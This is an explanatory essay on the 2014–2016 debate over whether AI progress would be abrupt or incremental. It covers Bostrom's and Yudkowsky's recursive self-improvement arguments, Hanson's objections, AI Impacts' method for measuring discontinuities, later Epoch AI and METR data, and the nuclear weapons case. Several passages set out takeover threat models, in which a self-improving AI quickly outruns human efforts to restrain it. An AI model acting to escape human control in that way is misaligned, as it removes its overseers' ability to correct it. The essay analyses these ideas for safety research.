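# Evidence on sudden and gradual AI progress available to safety researchers in 2014–2016

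## The dispute over abrupt and incremental AI progress in 2014–2016

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers study how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend and cause no serious harm, including future systems more capable than humans. Researchers published the field's first technical research agendas between 2014 and 2016. These researchers mostly expected machines to match and then pass human abilities at some point, but they disagreed about how AI would progress toward that point.

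One side of the dispute held the abrupt premise, that AI capability would at some point rise far faster than earlier trends suggested, leaving little warning. The other held the incremental premise, that powerful AI would arrive through many modest improvements, with weaker systems visible beforehand. Neither premise implies a date, so a person could expect an abrupt rise in a hundred years or an incremental one within twenty. Incremental progress could also be fast. The economist Robin Hanson, the best-known critic of the abrupt premise, expected machine intelligence to shorten the world economy's doubling time from roughly fifteen years in 2014 to between a month and a year.

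### The people and their positions

The argument for an abrupt rise goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than any human at all intellectual activities could therefore design an even better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process in which AI systems improve AI systems, with each gain speeding up the next, is now called recursive self-improvement.

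Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed Good's remark into a position on the pace of AI progress. He defended it against Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* (2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own capabilities). Yudkowsky set out the premise of abrupt progress at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that whether progress is abrupt depends on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

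Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the premise its most widely read statement in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the step from human-level to radically superhuman AI slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days, and he thought a fast or moderate step more likely than a slow one. In his equation, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power (the effort that people or machines put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. If effort then grows in proportion to intelligence *I*, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*, where *c* is a constant and *R* is recalcitrance. Intelligence then grows exponentially if *R* is constant, linearly if *R*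 rises in proportion to *I*, and faster than exponentially if *R* falls. Bostrom's equation holds by definition, so the disagreement is about how *R* changes and how soon the crossover comes.

In 2014, Hanson answered Bostrom's book with the objection he had made to Yudkowsky six years earlier. He accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and that growth might then accelerate a great deal, but he rejected the idea that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go from weaker than a single person to stronger than everyone else combined within weeks. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Bostrom was therefore about whether the gains would occur in one place or across the whole economy, rather than how fast the total would grow.

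Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, held a similar view about the spread of the gains. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), he expected economic growth to accelerate, probably by a factor of ten or more, human wages to fall, and non-human values to partly shape the future. Readers who know him as the main defender of gradual progress are usually thinking of *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which was not available to anyone writing an agenda in 2016. In that essay, he argued that someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the real thing, and that the slightly worse version will already transform the world.

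Katja Grace set out to collect evidence rather than defend a side. As a visiting fellow at MIRI she surveyed progress in six areas of algorithms research, and she then led AI Impacts, which publishes research on when and how advanced AI might arrive. Hsu, in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, reported that researchers from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, founded the project, that Elon Musk's donations helped to fund it, and that it offered $50 to $500 for well-documented historical examples of sudden technological leaps. MIRI, which had hosted Grace, was the institute most committed to the premise of abrupt progress, and the bounties paid for examples of jumps, not of smooth progress. Any bias in the collection should therefore favour the abrupt side, which gives some weight to Grace's conclusion in September 2016. She told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Katja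 Grace*, that big jumps "are fairly rare, so that should not be the default expectation".

### Three claims inside the abrupt premise

People who argued about whether AI progress would be abrupt often had different claims in mind, and evidence for one claim does not necessarily support another.

The most modest claim is that performance on a single task can jump. If this task claim is true, charts of the best score on a task over time should occasionally show a discontinuity, a single advance far above the extrapolated trend. Someone who denies it should expect records to climb in small steps nearly everywhere. By 2016 researchers had decades of scores for several tasks, so they could test the claim directly. The task claim is compatible with the incremental premise, because powerful AI needs many abilities, and these may jump at different times. Suppose a system's overall usefulness is the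 average of its scores on a hundred tasks, and one task at a time leaps from 0 to 100. The average rises by only one point at each leap, even though every task's chart contains a discontinuity.

The generality claim, which is stronger, is that a system's ability across many kinds of task can jump before AI contributes much to its own improvement. The clearest evidence would be a single change of method that raises scores on many unrelated tasks at about the same time, by more than the extra computers, data and money can explain. Data on one task cannot show this pattern, however steep the jump. Other technologies can offer indirect support if some of them gained a whole class of uses at once after passing a threshold.

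Good's argument rests on the feedback claim, that recursive self-improvement will make progress explosive once AI does enough of the work of AI research. This claim predicts very little about the past. If software does 1% of the work of AI research, doubling the software's speed makes research as a whole only about 0.5% faster, which is too little to detect in a noisy record. If software does 90% of the work, the same doubling makes research about 80% faster. Believers and sceptics would therefore both expect a smooth record from the years when software did only 1% of the work.

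Yudkowsky made this point with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group started in Chicago in December 1942. The behavior of the pile of uranium and graphite depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While *k* stayed below 1, each withdrawal of the control rod raised the neutron level, which then settled at a new steady value. At *k* = 1.0006, the level instead doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later. The growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If *k* had reached 1.0006 on the prompt neutrons alone, which emerge immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An observer who relied on the earlier graph of neutron levels and had no theory of the atom would have expected the level to flatten again.

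Yudkowsky added that he intended no argument by analogy, and the example supports both sides of the dispute. Below the threshold, a steady source of neutrons builds up to a level proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 times the source at *k* = 0.9 and 100 times at *k* = 0.99. The inverse of that level falls in a straight line towards zero as *k* approaches 1, so someone who knew to plot it could have seen the threshold coming. Fermi had also worked out beforehand between which two layers of uranium the pile would pass the threshold. Nobody in 2014 had a comparable theory of intelligence, as Yudkowsky admitted.

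He used the same number as a metaphor to distinguish three views of what happens when an AI invests in itself. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more effort, so an amount of work *w* returns only log(*w*), and reinvesting that return yields log(*w* + log(*w*)). If *w* is one million, the first return is about 13.8 (using the natural logarithm), and reinvesting it adds only about 0.00001 to the next return. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy over many decades. AI adds to growth gradually, and no single system contributes more than a small fraction of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. In the "intelligence explosion", the prompt *k* is well above 1, and the first system to get sustained returns from improving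 itself quickly gets far ahead, either by rewriting its software or by acquiring far more hardware without waiting for new chip factories.

The history of AI research offers some evidence about which of these is nearer the truth, but only by showing how much improvement a given amount of research has produced and whether further improvement has required more research. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) suggested that if algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She also cautioned that past rates are weak guides to the rates after human-level AI, because superhuman researchers would be more productive than human ones and would probably attract far more investment.

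The fast progress in Bostrom's argument begins at human-level AI. Progress up to that level could be smooth, with many weaker systems visible along the way, and still become explosive afterwards. A historical study that found no jumps would therefore count against the task claim, and somewhat against the generality claim, but would not affect most of Bostrom's reasoning.

### Reasons offered before the evidence came in

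In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, Grace (2015) listed four reasons observers expected a massive jump in AI: software seems open to groundbreaking insights, new algorithms can be used immediately because they don't require new factories, intelligent behaviour may rest on a few simple ingredients, and recursive self-improvement could speed up software development.

The appeal to insight is essentially an argument for the generality claim. Bostrom described a case in which every part of a capable system is ready except one. Adding the last idea takes the system from nearly useless to very able, although years of work on the other parts had barely improved its performance. Whether AI is like this depends on how few ingredients intelligence has, so the appeal to insight depends on the appeal to simplicity. Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue for simplicity. The step from *Homo erectus*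 to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that natural selection did not have to work exponentially harder for each further gain in intelligence. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns the difficulty of improving brains by selection, which is only weak evidence about the difficulty of improving programs by engineering.

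Fast deployment is a different kind of reason to expect abrupt progress. It shortens the time between a discovery and its effects, which leaves people less time to respond, but it does not make the discovery itself any larger.

Yudkowsky distrusted the historical growth rate mainly because humans have never been able to use their gains to improve their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers all brought gains that people put to many uses, but none of those uses gave them faster neurons or better low-level mental procedures. An AI could use its gains to improve itself in these ways. If this is right, the steady growth of the past came from a process that lacked its strongest feedback loop, and extrapolating from it would underestimate future growth.

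Hanson based his case for the incremental premise on how innovation usually happens. Most technologies improve through many small changes by many people, and he saw no reason for AI to be an exception. He argued that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks, which takes many well-made parts, or modules. A project that wanted to out-innovate the world across the board would need better versions of thousands of modules, and no single change would improve them all. He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" in his workshop. He also asked why feedback should favour one project, since better software tools help the rest of the world write software too. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, which took place after the end of 2016, records him repeating the general point that most innovation is "lots of little things",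 with a few bigger things once in a while.

Some of this evidence was personal and dated. Hanson had worked in AI for nine years, ending about twenty years before he answered Bostrom, and he recalled no case in which one reasonable overall design did much better than another. He thought the good ideas behind most software gains already existed and had been waiting for cheaper hardware. His experience predates the methods behind the AI results of 2012 and after, so those results were a fair test of his view. He made an exception for software copies of scanned human brains, which he wrote might bring a sudden gain because a copy that almost works is not very useful. He thus accepted that a technology with a threshold can improve suddenly, which leaves open only whether ordinary AI software has one.

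Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson reasoned from how technologies usually behave and asked for a strong reason to make an exception. Yudkowsky wanted to reason from the mechanism that produces growth. He warned against analogies to supposedly similar historical events, because a trend can break when the mechanism behind it changes. He did not conclude that history was useless. He proposed that each party write down its assumed curve of returns and state which observations would refute it, and he offered this task as an open problem. The standard is reasonable but hard for his own side to meet, because the feedback claim rules out so few observations from before the feedback starts.

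### Why the answer mattered to a research agenda

Grace studied the question because its answer affects which other evidence researchers should trust. If AI will arrive through the continuation of existing processes, researchers can make useful forecasts by measuring how fast programs are improving and how far they have to go, or by tracking how quickly machines replace workers. "If you expect progress to be abrupt and uneven", she wrote in her 2015 post, "these indicators are much less informative." In that case, a flat trend would be weak evidence that AI is far off, and a safety researcher who waited for an upturn before starting work might start too late.

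Researchers' choice of problems depends on which premise they accept. If progress is incremental, they can study today's systems, fix their small failures, and apply the lessons to slightly stronger successors. If progress is abrupt, the first system that matters may differ greatly from anything available for study, and there may be no time for a second attempt, so theory that does not depend on current designs becomes more valuable. Yudkowsky concluded that in the explosive case, plans that rely on people reacting to an AI and restraining it would probably fail in the long run, and the preferences of the first strongly self-improving system could settle the outcome. In his sketch of the combustion case, the disruption is unprecedented but slow enough to give people some chance to respond.

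The agendas of the period differ along these lines. In their agenda for MIRI, written at the end of 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein called largely for mathematical theory about highly capable reasoners. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues framed their problems in terms of the learning systems of the day. Views about pace alone don't explain either agenda, because training and taste also shape what people choose to work on. Still, it is hard to justify committing heavily to either kind of work without some opinion on how much warning there will be.

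In 2015, Grace also noted very preliminary research suggesting that AI researchers gave much more pessimistic answers when asked about rates of progress than when asked directly when human-level AI would arrive. They may have expected progress to become abnormally fast, though she thought many other explanations were possible.

### Terms for reading the evidence

Most of the striking AI results of these years came from neural networks. A neural network is a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes the result on. The weights determine what the network does, and programmers don't write them by hand. "Deep learning" is the use of neural networks with many layers.

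Training sets the network's weights. A computer runs the network on an example, such as a photograph labelled "dog", measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over many examples. Results therefore depend on the amount of data and computing power as well as the design, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from a new idea.

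A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring, which lets people compare programs from different years and see trends. But Grace warned in 2013 that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. For example, speech recognition is easier to score under set conditions than in all the places people might want to use it.

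The Elo rating is the usual measure of skill in games. Only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.50, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. Steady yearly gains in Elo thus mean that each year's best program has the same expected score against the previous year's best. Those gains may depend on rapidly growing inputs, since Yudkowsky noted that exponential increases in computing power seem to produce only linear gains in chess ratings.

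### The evidence by date

Everything in the table was public by the end of 2016. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, won its first match against a professional in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016. AI Impacts substantially revised the page that became *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) in 2020, so the totals it now gives were not available during 2014–2016.

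| Date | What became public | Claim it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | Microsoft researchers report far fewer errors in transcribing telephone conversations with a deep neural network | Task |
| October 2012 | A neural network, later called AlexNet, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin | Task; generality, when set beside speech |
| August 2013 | Grace surveys progress in six areas of algorithms research and finds mostly incremental improvement | Task; feedback, through rates of return |
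| January 2015 | Grace announces a first list of abrupt jumps in other technologies | Task and generality, by analogy |
| February 2015 | AI Impacts publishes the first version of its page on discontinuous progress | Task and generality, by analogy |
| January 2016 | DeepMind discloses that AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 | Task |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 | Task |
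| September 2016 | Grace tells Kumar that big technological jumps are fairly rare | Task and generality, by analogy |
| October 2016 | Microsoft researchers report that their system matches professional transcribers on recorded conversations | Task |

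## What counts as a discontinuity

Testing the task claim requires a rule for deciding which advances count as discontinuities. AI Impacts measures an advance in years, by how much earlier it came than expected from the previous trend. It uses years because the same gain can represent very different amounts of progress: 200 units is one year's progress in a field that gains 200 units a year, but 100 years' progress in a field that gains two.

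### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. The analyst takes the last record before the advance, estimates how fast the earlier records had been rising, and computes:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, the record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. It took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

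Because the measure subtracts the elapsed years, a jump that only brings a record back to its trend is not a discontinuity. If a record stands still for a century and then gains exactly a century's worth of expected progress in one step, the discontinuity is zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it represents 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate and large if it represents at least 100 years. "Substantial" covers both. These thresholds are conventions. Because the formula divides by the past rate, a small gain can easily exceed them if the record was nearly flat before. For example, if a record has been rising by 0.1 units a year, a gain of 2 units within a year is a discontinuity of 19 years, even if 2 units makes no practical difference.

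AI Impacts has rules for estimating the past rate of progress. It assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless the data very clearly follow another curve. It treats a trend that doesn't bend upwards as linear and leans towards an exponential in doubtful cases. The rate is the average gain between the first and last points of the part of the record the analyst considers relevant. Assessing a new point requires at least two earlier points, since a single point doesn't establish a trend. When a value is uncertain, AI Impacts uses the highest figure it is confident the machine reached, so a result between 10 and 12 is recorded as 10. If it knows only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, it dates the improvement to 2015.

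The formula gives a figure even when earlier progress was too irregular to support one. Suppose two records each gained 10 units over the past five years. The first gained 2 units every year, while the second gained 0, 9, 0, 1 and 0. If each then gains 24 units in one year, the formula gives both a discontinuity of 11 years. The jump in the first record is a clear break, but the second record was so uneven that five observations are too few to estimate its true rate well. AI Impacts therefore asks a researcher to judge whether each discontinuity clearly departs from an established trend, and calls it robust if so. Because this is a judgment, careful people could disagree about borderline cases.

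Researchers in 2016 had the idea of a discontinuity but not the full set of rules. In 2015, AI Impacts offered bounties, described in the magazine Discover, for examples of "discontinuous technological progress". But it first published its methodology in June 2019, and the rules above come from a revision that year, which made its earlier work on the case studies more consistent. Discontinuities calculated with these rules can only be used to check what people believed in 2016.

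### How the choices change the answer

The same data can give very different results on different scales. Suppose the best image-recognition program mislabels 40% of test images in 2000, 20% in 2010 and 10% in 2012. An analyst could plot the error rate itself, its logarithm (which counts halvings) or its reciprocal (the number of images per error).

| Scale | 2000 | 2010 | 2012 | Past yearly rate | Discontinuity |
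|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 40 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 ÷ 2 − 2 = 3 years |
| Halvings of the error rate since 2000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 ÷ 0.1 − 2 = 8 years |
| Images per error | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 5 ÷ 0.25 − 2 = 18 years |

The 2012 program exceeds the ten-year threshold only on the reciprocal scale. No program could have exceeded it on the plain error rate, because even a perfect one would have removed only 20 percentage points of error. That would have been ten years of progress in two years, a discontinuity of eight years.

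For a quantity with no upper limit, the choice is usually between a linear and an exponential trend. If the record in AI Impacts' example took fifty years to climb from 500 to 600 units, a linear trend gives the discontinuity of 95 years. Under an exponential trend, gains get larger as the record grows, so the discontinuity is only about 74 years. AI Impacts prefers exponentials in doubtful cases, which therefore tends to make discontinuities in such records smaller.

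Grace warned in 2013 that progress which is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by another. Her example was a chess program whose speed keeps doubling. The number of positions it examines grows exponentially and its Elo rating grows linearly, while the number of moves it looks ahead grows only with the logarithm of its speed. A person could therefore accurately describe the same program's progress as fast or slow, depending on the measure.

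In her view, the right scale depends on what the analyst wants to know and may not be the most intuitive one. In machine translation, she argued, an extra percentage point of accuracy probably adds much more usefulness when accuracy is above 90% than when it is around 30%, so usefulness could rise steadily even as gains in percentage points slow. For the feedback claim, she suggested measuring progress on the same scale as the inputs to research, because the question there is whether each unit of improvement is enough to produce the next one.

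The choice of metric matters as much as the scale. A new fruit-picking machine might pick 300 kilograms an hour when the previous year's record was 100 and had been rising by 5 a year. That would be a 39-year discontinuity in picking speed. If the machine costs three times as much per hour to run, picking a kilogram costs the same as before, and farmers have little reason to buy the machine. AI Impacts listed eight metrics for the cotton gin, from the amount ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions to the number of injured workers. It also excluded metrics that would be discontinuous for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

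The result also depends on how much of the earlier record the analyst uses. Suppose a record stood at 100 in 1900, 110 in 1960, 150 in 1980 and 170 in 1985. It rose by 2 a year from 1960 to 1980, so by that trend the final gain of 20 is a discontinuity of 5 years. It rose by only 0.625 a year from 1900 to 1980, and by that trend the discontinuity is 27 years. The shorter period seems the better guide here because the trend steepened after 1960. Analysts don't have this choice in a new field. AI Impacts, for example, had only two years of earlier contest results to compare with AlexNet.

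Long gaps between measurements can hide a jump or create one. Suppose a record rises by 1 unit a year, leaps by 15 units in one year, and then stands still for ten. Yearly measurements would show a discontinuity of 14 years. Someone who measured only at the beginning and end of those eleven years would find 15 years of progress in 11 and report a discontinuity of 4 years. Now suppose the yearly gain rises from 1 unit to 3 and stays there for ten years. Yearly measurements would never show a discontinuity of more than 2 years, but someone who next measured after ten years would find 30 years of progress and report a discontinuity of 20 years.

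### Cases that resemble discontinuities

A change of slope is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, and at first it can be impossible to distinguish from a single jump. If a record rises by 1 unit a year for fifty years and by 20 units a year from then on, the first fast year is a discontinuity of 19 years. The second is a discontinuity of about 14 years if the analyst averages over the whole record. AI Impacts generally accepts a new, faster trend after two discontinuities in a row, so it would count the third fast year as normal. Anyone who looked at a striking new AI result in 2016 could not yet know whether it was a single jump or the start of faster progress.

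A milder change of slope never counts as a discontinuity. If the yearly gain doubles from 1 unit to 2, each year adds only one extra year of progress at the old rate, but after thirty years the record is thirty years ahead of the old trend. A history without discontinuities can therefore still include the large departures from old trends that the abrupt premise predicts.

Surprise depends on the forecasters as well as the technology. Suppose a program's rating climbs from 2,000 to 2,500 at a steady 50 points a year, and experts predict that it will need twenty more years to reach 2,700. If it stays on trend, it gets there in four, and the experts are wrong by sixteen years even though progress never jumped. Progress can also jump without surprising anyone. If a builder publishes plans for a tower twice as tall as any other and opens it six years later, the height record jumps, but everyone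 expected it. Experts' mistakes about AI are therefore evidence of how much warning people had in practice. They support the claim that progress jumped only if the experts had been basing their forecasts on the trend.

Fast progress can be steady. For example, a program's output might double every year, starting from 1% of the amount a business would find useful. Each year brings exactly one year of progress on that exponential trend, so the discontinuity is always zero. The program becomes useful in under seven years, and about half of the growth comes in the last year. Customers who first hear of it then will think it appeared suddenly, although people who had been plotting its output had several years of warning.

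Some jumps come from extra inputs rather than better ideas. Suppose scores on a benchmark have risen by 10 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, and computing power has grown tenfold every five years, so scores have risen by 2 points a year. A company then trains a program with a thousand times the previous year's computing power and gains 30 points. That is 15 years of progress at the earlier rate in a single year, a discontinuity of 14 years. The input-adjusted progress is zero, because a thousandfold increase in computing power should bring 30 points. The jump in the score is real to someone worried about a lack of warning, whatever its cause, but the cause matters for predicting the next jump, since the company may not be able to afford another thousandfold increase.

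Adjusting for inputs is hard. Grace pointed out that even when a chess project belongs to one person, nobody knows how much time that person spends on it or how much the wider community contributes. She therefore assumed that the number of people in a field stays roughly stable over a few years, so that a sudden jump probably has another cause, and she subtracted the known rate of hardware improvement from total progress. This approach is reasonable for a small field that attracts steady effort, but much weaker when a wealthy company enters and multiplies the field's computing power and staff within a year or two.

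The hardest case is a laboratory that improves steadily in secret and publishes once. Suppose the public record on a task rises by 2 points a year. The laboratory starts at the public level, improves its own program by 6 points a year for eight years, and then publishes. It has gained 48 points in eight years, which would take 24 years at the public rate, so the public record has a discontinuity of 16 years. The laboratory's private record has only a change of slope. Which record to use depends on the question. A historian of invention would want the private one, while a safety researcher outside the laboratory would care more about the public one. The case fits only half of the incremental premise, since each improvement is modest but nobody outside can see the weaker systems.

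### The objection about the choice of trend

The measure is arguably arbitrary, because the analyst chooses the trend. For any record that keeps rising, the analyst can construct a scale on which all of it, including the jump, forms a straight line. The choice can also change the result when the curves are ordinary ones. AI Impacts counted eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when it used a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date.

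The usual reply to this objection is to report several scales together, which answers part of it. If an advance exceeds ten years on the linear, logarithmic and reciprocal scales, the choice among them doesn't matter. If the scales disagree, readers can see which assumption the conclusion rests on. AI Impacts used all three for AlexNet and found less than ten years on each. Reporting all three prevents an analyst from quietly picking the most convenient scale, but the results still depend on the same metric and earlier data, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it looks. A curve fitted after seeing the jump also deserves less trust than one already in use, because people could have based their expectations only on the curve they already had.

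### How researchers measure trends now

In 2016, researchers had separate records for chess, Go, image recognition, speech and other tasks, but no single index of general AI capability and no agreed way to combine the records into one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has since built such an index. Its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a score that combines nearly forty benchmarks, so that models tested on different problems can be compared on one scale.

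In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch fitted two lines that had to meet where the slope changed, so the analysis could detect a change in slope but not a jump in the score.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed that restriction. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. This test leaves less to the analyst's judgement than AI Impacts' rules do, but it needs more data points than most AI benchmarks had in 2016. Three of the four measures had accelerated. The curve that predicted them best had separate lines for "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before answering, and for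 other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. The fourth measure, in which a model gets only five attempts to write working code, showed no acceleration.

The jump that came with the first reasoning models is small by AI Impacts' ten-year standard. In data that Epoch AI collected up to September 2026, the best model's score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 in September 2024, when those models appeared. Epoch's trend for other models is 6 points a year, so the discontinuity is about 0.9 years. Using only the scores available before the jump gives a past rate of about 3 points a year and a discontinuity of about two years. A ten-year threshold suits technologies with centuries of records. AI changes so quickly that an advance could fall far below that threshold and still leave safety researchers with much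 less time than they had planned for.

Something close to the secret laboratory case has also occurred. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on internal data from the AI developer Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. With the unreleased models included, the data do not fit a single step up with no change in the rate afterwards, though Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could see that pattern. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that an earlier estimate, without the unreleased models, was 1.7 times.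 It also reported that METR thought progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up comes from the choice of baseline.

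## Jumps in the history of other technologies

AI Impacts published *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* on December 31, 2014, and Grace announced the list nine days later. The short list had a couple of very large jumps, a couple of smaller ones, some interesting but uncertain cases, and many proposed cases that nobody had checked yet. Her team had usually looked into each listed case just enough to confirm that progress had been abrupt and to get rough rates before and during the jump.

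The team also kept track of candidates that failed. In *Penicillin and syphilis* (February 2015), Grace asked whether penicillin had been a leap or just an excellent discovery that followed a slightly less excellent one. She mentioned a new list of cases that the team had investigated but not added to the main list.

In August 2015, *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) announced bounties for further examples of such jumps. AI Impacts (2015) wanted jumps of more than twenty times normal annual progress, ideally within less than a year, and preferred measures that covered a broad category over measures of one specific product. At the time it knew of two good examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and one moderate one. It expected to pay about $500 for another example as good as nuclear weapons. The offer closed after 3 November 2016.

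A safety researcher at the end of 2016 could therefore read about a few jumps and a few failed candidates, but could not calculate from them how often jumps happen. In September 2016, Grace remarked that big jumps are "fairly rare", partly because good examples had been hard to find. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), she wrote that she now considered this difficulty less informative, because better suggestions had arrived later and her team had found many discontinuities where it wasn't looking for them.

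### Nuclear weapons

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the mass of TNT needed to match one unit of its mass. Grace noted in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, was about 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

Grace measured this jump in doublings. Relative effectiveness had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once. At two doublings per 1,100 years, eleven would take 6,050 years, which is close to her estimate of 6,000 years of progress in one step. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a revised figure of about 7,000 years.

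The jump appears whichever trend is used, though its size varies. On a linear trend, a rise from 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years is 0.0015 a year, so reaching 4,500 would take about three million years. AI Impacts also tried an exponential trend that left out the early figure for gunpowder, and the jump still equalled more than 3,000 years of progress. The data slightly understate the jump because they count the whole weight of the nuclear bomb but only the explosive material in conventional bombs.

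Grace traced the jump mainly to physics in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015). Chemical reactions release far less energy than nuclear reactions. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and compressed hydrogen, the most energy-dense chemical fuel in her table, stores 142. Tritium, the least energy-dense nuclear source in the table, stores about 580,000. The table lists nothing between hydrogen and tritium, so explosives could not have improved through that range in small steps.

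A gap in the physics doesn't guarantee a jump. The first jet-powered cars to beat piston-engined cars were only slightly faster, and jet-powered cars then improved more quickly. Early nuclear weapons could in principle have been only slightly better than conventional explosives, if only a tiny share of the fuel had reacted. Grace thought this was not feasible, because a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass to sustain the chain reaction. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are quite possible, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. Another reader replied that its energy per unit of weight was still much closer to that of other nuclear weapons than to that of conventional explosives. Neither reader settled whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in 1945. If so, the size of the jump depended partly on what the engineers chose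 to build.

Materials for the atomic bomb were also scarce. In the discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argued that this scarcity limited how many trial versions engineers could make, and that producing more uranium and plutonium was part of the technological progress behind the bomb. A chart of that production would probably have shown progress before 1945, but outsiders could not have used it as a warning because the project was secret.

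The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase in spending on explosives research. In Grace's account, the money affected when the bomb arrived more than the size of the jump in explosive power. Any nuclear weapon that worked properly would have been far more powerful for its weight than TNT, however slowly its builders had spent the money.

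Cost-effectiveness shows no clear jump. Grace, in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), put the cost of building one more early bomb at about $25 million, against $21 million for the equivalent amount of TNT. AI Impacts later converted the costs to 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
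| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bomb, average including development | $111,000 |

These prices are not strictly comparable because the conventional ones cover only the explosive material. Even so, it is unclear that early nuclear weapons were cheaper per unit of energy. AI Impacts also had no long series of earlier prices, so it could not estimate a past rate of progress or measure a discontinuity.

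Grace considered two reasons why cost might change more smoothly than power. The first was that people may start a project as soon as it becomes slightly better than the alternatives, so no project starts out much cheaper than them. She did not think this explained the nuclear case, since physicists had generally thought such weapons impossible until a few years before their use, and nobody had been waiting for them to become affordable. She found more support for the second reason, that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and find many small ones. If so, energy per dollar should improve more smoothly than energy per kilogram.

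Armies wanted cheap explosive energy only as a means to other ends, and Grace thought the total cost of deploying weapons might have changed more abruptly than the cost of the explosives. One aircraft could deliver a 20-kiloton nuclear bomb, whereas delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would take 2,000 flights at ten tons a flight.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the failed forecast

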